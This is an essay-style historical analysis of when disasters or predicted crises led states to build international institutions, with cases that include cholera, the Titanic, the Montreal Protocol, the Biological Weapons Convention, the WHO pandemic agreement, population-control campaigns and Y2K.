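Ignorance about the cause of a disaster can delay an agreement, as it did with cholera. Delegates from twelve states met in Paris for six months in 1851 and 1852 but could not agree on whether the disease was contagious. Seafaring countries also disliked quarantine because it delayed their ships. Only three states ratified the resulting text, and two of them later withdrew. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, gave Europeans a new reason to worry because it shortened the journey from India, where the earlier epidemics had begun. Robert Koch identified the bacterium in the 1880s, though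 some scientists continued to dispute its role. The convention of 1892 had a much narrower aim than the 1851 conference and covered only ships passing through the canal.

Governments needed no new science to respond to the sinking of the *Titanic*. The ship carried about 2,200 people and had lifeboat places for fewer than 1,200, which was more than British law required. Thirteen states met in London in November 1913 and agreed on a convention by January. It required a lifeboat place for everyone on board and continuous radio watch on large passenger ships, and it divided the cost of a North Atlantic ice patrol among states. The First World War prevented the convention from taking full effect, and states replaced it in 1929, but several governments had already put parts of it into their own laws.

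Gas warfare took much longer to produce a strong institution. States had agreed in 1899 not to fire projectiles filled with poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres instead, and other armies soon used gas too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and it had no inspectors. Iraq used chemical weapons repeatedly in the 1980s, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions in response. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession and provides for inspections, followed in 1993. By then the Cold War was over, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks. Iraq's attacks and the end of the Cold War may explain the convention better than the First World War does, since they were far more recent.

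### Disasters that led to little

After the First World War, the League of Nations set up a health organisation, but more because of typhus and other epidemics in eastern Europe than because of influenza. When states revised the sanitary conventions in 1926, they kept their focus on diseases such as cholera and plague. The WHO started an international network of influenza laboratories only in 1952.

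There are several likely reasons. Wartime censors had kept early news of the influenza out of many newspapers, and the war took up much of the public's attention. Doctors did not know what caused the disease, and many blamed a bacterium; researchers did not isolate the human influenza virus until 1933. Quarantine worked badly against an infection that spread so quickly. Negotiators in 1919 might therefore have had few useful measures to put in a treaty.

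On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over the city. The gas killed several thousand people, far more than died in the first months after Chernobyl. The leak was sudden and harmful and became world news at once, which gave it most of the features of a focusing event. It did change national laws. India passed a broad environmental protection act in 1986, and the United States required companies to disclose hazardous chemicals to the communities around them.

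The gas that leaked at Bhopal did not cross a border, so other governments could treat the disaster as an Indian problem or as the fault of the plant's American parent company. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents in 1993, but only about twenty states have ratified it.

These two cases are still hand-picked. A better way to correct for selection is to choose disasters by type, before looking at what followed. Historians usually count four influenza pandemics since 1900, which began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The first three led to no new international institution within a few years. WHO members adopted a framework for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines in 2011, after the fourth pandemic, but they had been negotiating it since 2007 because of a dispute over bird flu.

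Of the best-known large nuclear accidents (Kyshtym and Windscale in 1957, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011), only Chernobyl quickly led to new treaties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed stronger binding rules on reactor design, but in 2015 states settled for a non-binding declaration.

That makes one success in nine (11 per cent), or two if we include the influenza framework (22 per cent). Nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and other kinds of disaster might give a different rate. But either figure is far lower than you would guess from a list of famous institutions.

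### Which conditions separate the two groups?

Disasters seem more likely to lead to new institutions when people agree on the cause, at least when the cause points to a remedy. Regulators knew after the *Titanic* that ships needed more lifeboats. The delegates of 1851 and the doctors of 1918 had no comparable knowledge. COVID-19 complicates this, because scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence by January 2020, but its origin and who was to blame remained in dispute. Wilkinson and colleagues treat contested origins as one of the features that make a crisis least likely to produce governance.

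The harm also has to reach states that can write rules, and it helps if none of them expects to gain from it. Bhopal did not meet this condition, while Chernobyl and the financial crisis did. Again, the condition is not sufficient, since influenza in 1918 and COVID-19 both killed large numbers of people in the most powerful countries.

When an institution already exists, a crisis sometimes leads to major change and sometimes to little. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create them from scratch, and the cases of 1986 and 2009 fit this well. So does SARS, a respiratory disease that killed fewer than 800 people in 2002 and 2003. In 2005 states adopted much stronger health regulations, which they had been revising since 1995. States also had a health office in Paris in 1918, the IAEA in 2011 and the WHO in 2020, but those crises produced much less.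 A draft that many governments have already discussed may be more useful in a crisis than an organisation without one.

The most important condition may be how much powerful states have to give up. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report an accident whose radiation may cross a border, including its time, location and nature. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, also an IAEA treaty, lets each state decide whether it can help and on what terms. Both are weak by the standard of inspection with enforcement, since neither lets inspectors into a reactor or penalises a state for running a dangerous one.

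The quickest agreements in the table were mostly weak in this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest example of a strong institution, but it came 78 years after Ypres, by which time the great powers no longer saw much military value in the weapons. The United Nations was both quick and fairly strong, but its founders had just won a world war and exempted themselves from its strongest powers. None of these cases shows great powers responding to a disaster by quickly accepting strong controls on something they still wanted.

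New rules are also an imperfect sign that anyone has learned from a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues warn that much post-disaster legislation merely gives existing programmes more money. A count of treaties would not show this, nor would it distinguish a duty to report accidents from one to prevent them.

### Who was left out?

The victors of 1918 kept Germany out of the League until 1926. At the Paris peace conference, Japan proposed recognising the equality of nations, to counter racial discrimination. The proposal won 11 of the 17 votes cast in the League commission, but President Woodrow Wilson, in the chair, ruled that it needed unanimity. In 1945 most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote on the United Nations Charter. The cholera convention of 1892 placed its controls in Egypt, under a board on which European delegates held most of the seats.

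The financial crisis began in the United States but also hurt poorer countries, which had little say in the new rules that followed. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this exclusion helped entrench inequalities that persist today. The crisis did lead the Basel Committee to roughly double its membership in 2009, admitting large economies such as China, India and Brazil, but most developing countries remained outside.

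Speed and inclusion conflict. If every state has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, 20 states have an 82 per cent chance of agreeing unanimously, but 190 states have only a 15 per cent chance. Real negotiators can vote, trade concessions or go ahead without the holdouts, so the difference is usually smaller. Still, a government that wants rules before public attention fades has good reason to invite fewer countries.

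WHO members sought broad participation in the Pandemic Agreement. In May 2025 a committee of WHO members approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland among those abstaining. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, did not take part. The agreement gives the WHO no power to change or override national laws.

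Members reached agreement partly by leaving the hardest question, how to share pathogens and the benefits that come from them, to a later annex. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Developing countries fear that they will supply the pathogens and then get the vaccines last. In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Anonymity would make it very hard to hold a company to any promise to share what it made from them.

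States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they settle the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Members missed their original deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Some delegations saw no reason to hurry when the stakes were so high (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Their caution is understandable, since a country that gives up its bargaining power in haste may not get it back. But public attention has largely moved on, so richer countries are under much less pressure to make concessions.

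A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators planned three more rounds between January and March. If they meet the new deadline of May 2027, states will be able to start signing the agreement more than seven years after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to come into force.

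## Which dangers did states regulate before disaster struck?

In September 1987 dozens of states agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer, before anyone could identify a person harmed by the damage. States have also banned military bases in Antarctica, nuclear weapons in orbit, and lasers designed to blind soldiers, without a disaster prompting them. These agreements count against the view that only a crisis produces institutions. But most of them required little of their members, and the Soviet Union secretly violated another preventive agreement, the ban on biological weapons, on a huge scale.

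### From a hypothesis to a treaty

CFCs are cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. Manufacturers had used them since the 1930s, first in refrigerators and later in spray cans, foams and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. Because CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reactions do not use it up. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer would reach the ground.

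Some governments acted on the theory alone. The United States and some Nordic countries banned CFCs in most aerosols (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010). In 1977 the US Congress authorised regulation of any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health by affecting the stratosphere, so the regulator did not have to wait for proof.

The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, says in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the European Community relied largely on data from a few chemical companies. He says his team once came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Many poorer countries were indifferent. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that this was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution.

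In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but did not limit CFCs. They also passed a resolution that reopened talks and set a target of 1987 for a binding protocol. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on Benedick's book, reports that the United States and its allies introduced the resolution at the last moment and that European industry opposed it.

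Two months later, British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. This seasonal loss became known as the ozone hole. Formal talks began in December 1986, and states signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). Wealthier members had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and to 50 per cent from 1998.

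### Why states joined

The United States had an unusually strong reason to act. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoiding deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. If that was roughly right, the United States did not face a collective action problem, because it gained from cutting CFCs whatever other states did.

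American companies also had reasons to want a treaty, since they already faced possible regulation at home and a treaty would put their European competitors under the same limits. A coalition of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal talks began. Falkner (2005) discusses whether business influence over such treaties has become pervasive. The ozone case suggests that business influence was large but limited, because European producers opposed strong controls and still ended up with them.

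Substitutes made the cuts affordable, but most were not ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely. Dugoua (2021) tracked 14 candidate molecules through patents and scientific articles and concluded that the treaty led to much more research on them. Benedick similarly argues that the negotiators signalled to companies that research on substitutes would now be profitable. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for substitutes.

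The protocol also made it costly to stay out. It restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with states that had not joined, and the restrictions could be extended to products made with those chemicals. The United Nations Environment Programme's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) shows that the original treaty included an article on trade with states outside it.

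This kind of penalty hurts more as more states join. Suppose that each of ten states would save 2 units by leaving the work to others, but that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.5 units for each trading partner it loses. With three members, a state that stays out loses 1.5 units but saves 2, so it is still better off outside. With five members, it loses 2.5 and would do better to join. The example leaves out what members lose by refusing to trade, which would be considerable if most states stayed outside.

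The treaty took effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A government that ratified early therefore did not risk making the cuts alone.

The 1987 treaty gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply but offered them only "technical assistance". China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, stayed out. In 1990 members agreed on a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Trade restrictions might eventually have brought them in anyway, but the fund addressed the Indian diplomat's complaint.

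### Was the ozone hole the crisis?

Some accounts treat the Montreal Protocol as a response to the ozone hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the hole's discovery "spurred on" the negotiators. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* makes a similar claim, but adds that governments could act at once only because the Vienna conference had already authorised talks.

Benedick disputes that the ozone hole drove the agreement. During the talks, most scientists regarded it as an anomaly, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. The preamble to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987)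 calls the controls "precautionary measures".

The proof came after the signing. About two weeks later, scientists on an Antarctic expedition reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and related chemicals were the cause. DuPont said that month it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for wealthier countries forward to 1996.

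Benedick had a stake in showing that his delegation acted on science and foresight. Public alarm about the hole could also have made governments more willing to compromise, even if negotiators left it out of their formal arguments. We can be fairly confident that the decision to seek a treaty by 1987 did not depend on the hole, because the decision came first. The hole may well have made the 1987 cuts deeper. Proof of damage did much to bring about the complete phase-out, which mattered a lot because chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising under the original terms.

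States adopted the Montreal Protocol before anyone had observed mass harm to people. They acted first on a prediction and then on measurements of damage to the atmosphere. Ozone depletion therefore belongs among the dangers that states regulated when disaster was still only predicted, although by 1990 the prediction had become much easier to believe.

The warning could easily have come later. Chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without visibly affecting ozone, which then collapsed. The British group hesitated to publish because its results seemed unbelievable. According to Benedick, computers processing the American and Japanese satellite data had discarded the low readings as errors.

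Nobody had known that this threshold existed, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperation usually failed when the threshold was uncertain. States cooperated here anyway, probably because the United States expected to gain from every cut and trade restrictions gave other states reasons to join.

### Did the ozone treaty work?

World production of ozone-depleting substances fell by about 98 per cent between 1986 and 2016, from about 1.2 million tons to 23,000 tons, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Members have amended the treaty five times, most recently in 2016, and it now covers more than 90 chemicals, up from the original eight.

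The size of the ozone hole in any single year is much weaker evidence of the treaty's effect, because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency, reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) attributes to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. It peaked at 10.5 million square miles. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

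The protocol has no inspectors of its own. Members report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Judged by the standard of inspection with enforcement, the protocol is a fairly strong institution, because scientists can detect large-scale cheating in the atmosphere and members can restrict trade with a persistent offender. Rabe (2026) expects recent US hostility to climate policy to damage the system significantly but not destroy it.

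### Antarctica, space, lasers and asteroids

In the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired machine guns over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and sets the territorial claims aside without settling them. The treaty's main members can inspect any station at any time, which was remarkable during the Cold War. The states could accept these terms because no great power needed the continent for its defence.

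The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or to claim the Moon. An American nuclear test in space had damaged several satellites in 1962, so states had some evidence of the danger. But the United States and the Soviet Union gave up little, since missiles on the ground were more accurate and easier to control than orbiting bombs, and the treaty allows missiles to pass through space. It provides for visits to bases on the Moon but not for inspection of satellites. The ban may now require states to give up more than it did in 1967. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied this but vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

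By 1995 several armies had worked on lasers that could blind people, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. After a campaign by Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross, states agreed in October of that year to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban allows lasers that measure distances or disable sensors, even if they blind someone by accident, so armies kept the uses they valued most. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which, as Rhodes and Kemp point out, has no power to enforce its decisions.

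Work on the asteroid threat was under way long before the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass. A United Nations team had been studying the problem since 2001, and delegates were already meeting in Vienna to consider its proposals when the meteor struck. That December the UN General Assembly welcomed plans for two new bodies, the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group.

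Both bodies are weak institutions that cannot order or forbid a deflection mission. The network shares observations and issues warnings, and the advisory group brings space agencies together to plan how they might deflect an asteroid. Rhodes and Kemp judge the arrangements good at detection but limited in preparing for an impact, and vulnerable if a major partner withdraws. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 as high as 3 per cent. The network issued a warning, but further observations soon ruled out the impact, so nobody had to decide whether to launch a deflection mission.

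### The ban on biological weapons

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and three years later states opened for signature the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Japan had used such weapons in China during the Second World War, but no recent attack had created pressure for a treaty. American officials thought the weapons were unreliable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. It also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer states could copy.

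The convention was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, but it had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes Biopreparat, a secret network of laboratories and factories that operated from 1973 to 1991. Biopreparat produced large amounts of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. The paper puts its staff at more than 50,000, although some estimates that exclude the army's own laboratories are closer to 30,000.

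Evidence of the programme emerged in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the plant to settle the question. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

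Inspection might have made a difference. With even a 10 per cent chance of discovery by inspectors each year, the programme would have had only about a 19 per cent chance of staying hidden for the 16 years before Pasechnik defected. But it is hard to say whether 10 per cent is realistic, because a laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next, and a government can leave a site off its declarations.

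The United States cited this difficulty when it rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001. Its ambassador objected that the proposals would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts" at undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States was also concerned about commercial secrets. The objection about hidden sites has some force, but it judges the draft against perfect inspection, when the actual alternative was no inspection. Members still rely on annual reports, begun in 1987, about their own laboratories.

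The convention has had some value. The United States destroyed its stocks, and 187 states have accepted the ban. Its broad wording also helps it remain applicable as science advances. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that no binding treaty in this area mentions synthetic biology, but lawyers generally interpret the existing rules as covering new techniques. The convention restrained governments that had already decided against the weapons, but gave them little protection from a government that wanted them.

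### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | Cost of restraint | States that mattered most | Military value | Agreement on the science | Verification | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Antarctica, 1959** | Low | 12 | Low | Little in dispute | Inspection of any station | No military bases |
| **Outer space, 1967** | Low | 2 | Low at the time | Little in dispute | None for satellites | No known nuclear weapons in orbit |
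| **Biological weapons, 1972** | Low for the United States | 2 at first, many now | Disputed | Harm clear, usefulness disputed | None | Vast secret Soviet programme |
| **Ozone, 1987** | High at first, then falling | A few large producers | Very low | Partial until 1988 | Self-reporting, checked against the air | Production down about 98 per cent |
| **Blinding lasers, 1995** | Low | A few arms developers | Limited | Little in dispute | None | Ban widely accepted, other lasers allowed |
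| **Asteroids, 2013–14** | Very low | A few space agencies | Some, if deflection is possible | Strong | Shared observations | Warnings and plans, but no powers |

Agreement on the science seems to have mattered less here than it did for cholera or influenza, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol while the main theory was still in doubt. But they did share an assessment, a three-volume study of the ozone layer that about 150 scientists from several countries had worked on together. The negotiators therefore argued less about the facts than about how much risk to accept.

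### Do treaties achieve what they promise?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence. The team reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties among three or more countries and pooled the results of 82 in a meta-analysis. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 24,096 records to find the studies.

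The review found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference.

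Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties in these other areas are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. They also report signs that treaties have smaller effects when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each compromise weakens the text. This fits the earlier finding that speed and inclusion conflict.

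The review does not show that the Montreal Protocol failed. Its result for environmental treaties is an average, and a treaty that almost every state has joined is hard to study because few states remain outside it for comparison. The studies also covered only 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, Poirier told Nautilus.

States also choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to separate a treaty's effects from its members' prior intentions. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this selection bias is a problem, but argues that a treaty can both attract states that already intend to comply and change what they do after joining. The same bias might make enforcement look more effective than it is, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to comply with.

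The finding on oversight seems to contradict Wasil and colleagues, who call verification essential. But oversight in a human rights treaty often means a committee reading governments' own reports, which is different from inspectors visiting a chemical plant. Verification and penalties also depend on each other, because a state that faces no penalty can ignore an inspector's report, and members cannot punish a violation they never discover.

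### When early action was possible, and when it worked

Early action was easiest when a few states could settle the matter and none of them thought it was giving up something important. That was true of Antarctica, space and lasers, and the United States believed it was true of biological weapons. In most of the cases, officials or scientists had also prepared a proposal before public interest peaked. Much the same conditions helped governments agree after Chernobyl. How much states have to give up may therefore matter more than whether a disaster has struck, though looking only at dangers on which states acted will tend to turn up cases where they had little to give up.

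The Montreal Protocol is the main exception, because its members expected real economic costs. They reduced those costs by creating a market for substitutes and paying for poorer countries to switch, and they used trade restrictions to make staying out more expensive. They could also tighten the rules as the evidence improved, so they did not need to agree on a full phase-out in 1987. It is much harder to see how states could do the same for a weapon. Companies can replace CFCs with other coolants, but a government may find no substitute for a military advantage. The Soviet government apparently thought biological weapons were worth the risk of getting caught.

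## What became of other predicted global crises?

The scientists who warned about the ozone layer were right, and states acted on their warning. In the same decades, people predicted mass famine, the exhaustion of natural resources, a worldwide computer failure and dangerous climate warming. None of these forecasts led states to create a strong international institution. The harshest response to any of them came in the 1970s, when India's government acted against its own citizens.

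### Population and famine

The best-known forecast of famine came from Paul Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist at Stanford University. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. In the revised edition of 1971, he extended the period to include the 1980s.

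He reasoned that death rates in poor countries had fallen much faster than birth rates, so their populations were doubling every 20 to 35 years. He estimated the doubling time for the whole world at 37 years. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food supply in that time just to avoid becoming poorer.

This forecast was close on population, which took about 43 years to double from its 1968 level, but wrong on food. Farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertiliser and irrigation, and harvests grew faster than the population. Famines in countries such as Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia killed several million people in the 1970s and 1980s, but not hundreds of millions, and the world's death rate fell.

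Some critics overstate the contrast. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) compares 29.7 million deaths from large famines in the 1960s with 1.1 million in the 2010s. But most of the 1960s deaths come from the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which ended before Ehrlich wrote his book.

Population Connection, a group Paul Ehrlich helped to found, reports his argument that he meant the warnings in *The Population Bomb* to prevent the famines, and it says the rise in crop yields was unforeseeable. The first defence is inconsistent with his own claim that no programme could prevent the famines. The second is doubtful because an American aid official had coined the phrase "green revolution" two months before the book came out, and India harvested a record wheat crop that spring.

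Ehrlich wanted the United States to control its population, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and to push other countries to do the same. He recommended compulsory sterilisation for India, calling it "coercion in a good cause", according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*. In *Ecoscience* (1977), he and two co-authors discussed a "Planetary Regime", an international agency that might manage the world's natural resources and have some power to enforce agreed population limits.

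States had built a far weaker institution. In 1967 the United Nations set up a trust fund for population work, which became the UN Fund for Population Activities (UNFPA). It paid for family planning and censuses in countries that asked for help. In August 1974 governments met in Bucharest, where the United States and others wanted targets for lowering birth rates. Many poorer countries replied that poverty was the real problem. Karan Singh, India's health minister, said development was the best contraceptive. The final plan left population policy to each state and affirmed the right of couples to decide freely how many children to have.

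### Forced sterilisation in India

In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. The following April, Singh announced a new population policy that allowed states to make sterilisation compulsory. He now said it was not practical to wait for education and development to lower the birth rate.

Officials had sterilisation quotas to fill. Some teachers lost pay if they did not bring in enough people, and some families whose homes the government had demolished needed a sterilisation certificate to get a new plot. In some villages, police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976–77, about three times as many as in the year before. An official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations. Voters removed Gandhi's government in March 1977, and the campaign collapsed.

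Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says that the work of Ehrlich and his wife Anne encouraged both the Indian sterilisations and China's one-child policy. Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* says Ehrlich's book "triggered a wave of repression". "Triggered" seems too strong for India, which had run a national family planning programme since 1952 and had set sterilisation targets before the book appeared. Gandhi also declared the emergency to stay in power, not to prevent famine. But fear of overpopulation gave her government a justification that many foreigners accepted. The World Bank and UNFPA had helped pay for India's programme, and the bank's president praised the government's determination on a visit in November 1976.

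Compulsion was also unnecessary. Indian women had about five children each in 1977 and have about two today, so most of the decline came after the campaign ended. Birth rates fell steeply in Brazil, Thailand and other countries that did not force people to be sterilised.

In this case, a global danger strengthened the Indian state's power over its own people, not the global institutions that people often expect such dangers to strengthen. The plan that governments had adopted at Bucharest affirmed the right that India violated, but nobody had the power to enforce it.

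### Resource limits

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) considered a wider set of dangers. The Club of Rome, an international group of business leaders, officials and scientists, commissioned it from Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a computer model that linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. They ran the model under twelve sets of assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how people behaved, resources became scarce, industrial output fell in the first half of the twenty-first century, and population fell some decades later. When they doubled the supply of resources, growth continued for longer, but pollution then caused the collapse. In other runs, people limited population and industrial growth early enough to avoid a collapse.

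The book is often remembered for predicting that the world would run out of minerals before 2000. It did contain a table that people could read that way. For copper, the table showed how long the known reserves would last:

- 36 years at the 1970 rate of use
- 21 years if use kept growing by 4.6 per cent a year
- 48 years if use kept growing and reserves turned out to be five times as large

The modellers did not expect new discoveries to solve the problem because, with steady growth in use, five times as much copper lasts little more than twice as long. But known reserves are only what companies have found and can profitably mine, and higher prices lead them to look for more. Since 1972 the world has mined roughly twice the copper reserves known at that time, yet known reserves are now larger than they were then.

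In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next decade. Dorling notes that all five fell. The bet was a poor test of whether resources are limited, because metal prices also depend on recessions and wars. Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900.

The standard run is harder to judge. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington found that the data best fitted two of the model's later scenarios, only one of which ended in collapse. The two scenarios had barely begun to diverge by 2020, so a good fit up to then is only weak evidence for either one.

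Two American writers drew conclusions about government that the modellers had not. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), doubted that democracies could impose the necessary restraint and thought only more authoritarian governments might manage it. The political scientist William Ophuls titled a 1973 essay "Leviathan or Oblivion?", using Hobbes's name for the sovereign state. He argued in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977) that the need for a world government with enough power to coerce states had become overwhelming.

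States built nothing of the kind. The most important new body was the International Energy Agency, which rich oil importers founded in 1974 in response to the previous year's Arab oil embargo, not the forecast. Its members must hold emergency oil stocks, which protect them from supply interruptions rather than from oil running out.

But the book did influence policy in China. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced how Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, visited Europe in 1978 and came across population models inspired by the Club of Rome's work. His projections helped persuade Chinese leaders to adopt the one-child policy around 1980. By then, an earlier and sometimes coercive campaign had roughly halved the number of children per woman.

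### The year 2000 computer fault

To save expensive storage, programmers in the 1960s and 1970s recorded years with two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. Some faults appeared before 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, reports that in 1992 a 104-year-old American woman received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

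Predictions for 1 January 2000 varied widely. Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist, put the chance of a global recession as high as 70 per cent, and a minority expected technological society to collapse. But many officials were much calmer by the end of 1999. In December, Government Executive (1999) reported that the International Y2K Cooperation Center expected only a moderate impact.

The United Nations and the World Bank helped create this centre in February 1999. Delegates from about 120 countries had met two months earlier, and the official in charge of the American effort said that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". The centre sent bulletins to more than 400 people in over 170 countries about every ten days, organised regional meetings and tracked each country's progress. It could not inspect computers or order repairs, and it closed in March 2000.

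A weak institution was enough because most governments and companies wanted their own computers to work, whatever others did. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) adds that countries also wanted their neighbours and suppliers to be ready. They mostly lacked information, and they gave up little by sharing it.

Very little broke when the year 2000 began. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and a degraded spy satellite system. Estimates of the worldwide cost of preparing range from about $200 billion to $500 billion, and people still disagree about whether the spending was worthwhile.

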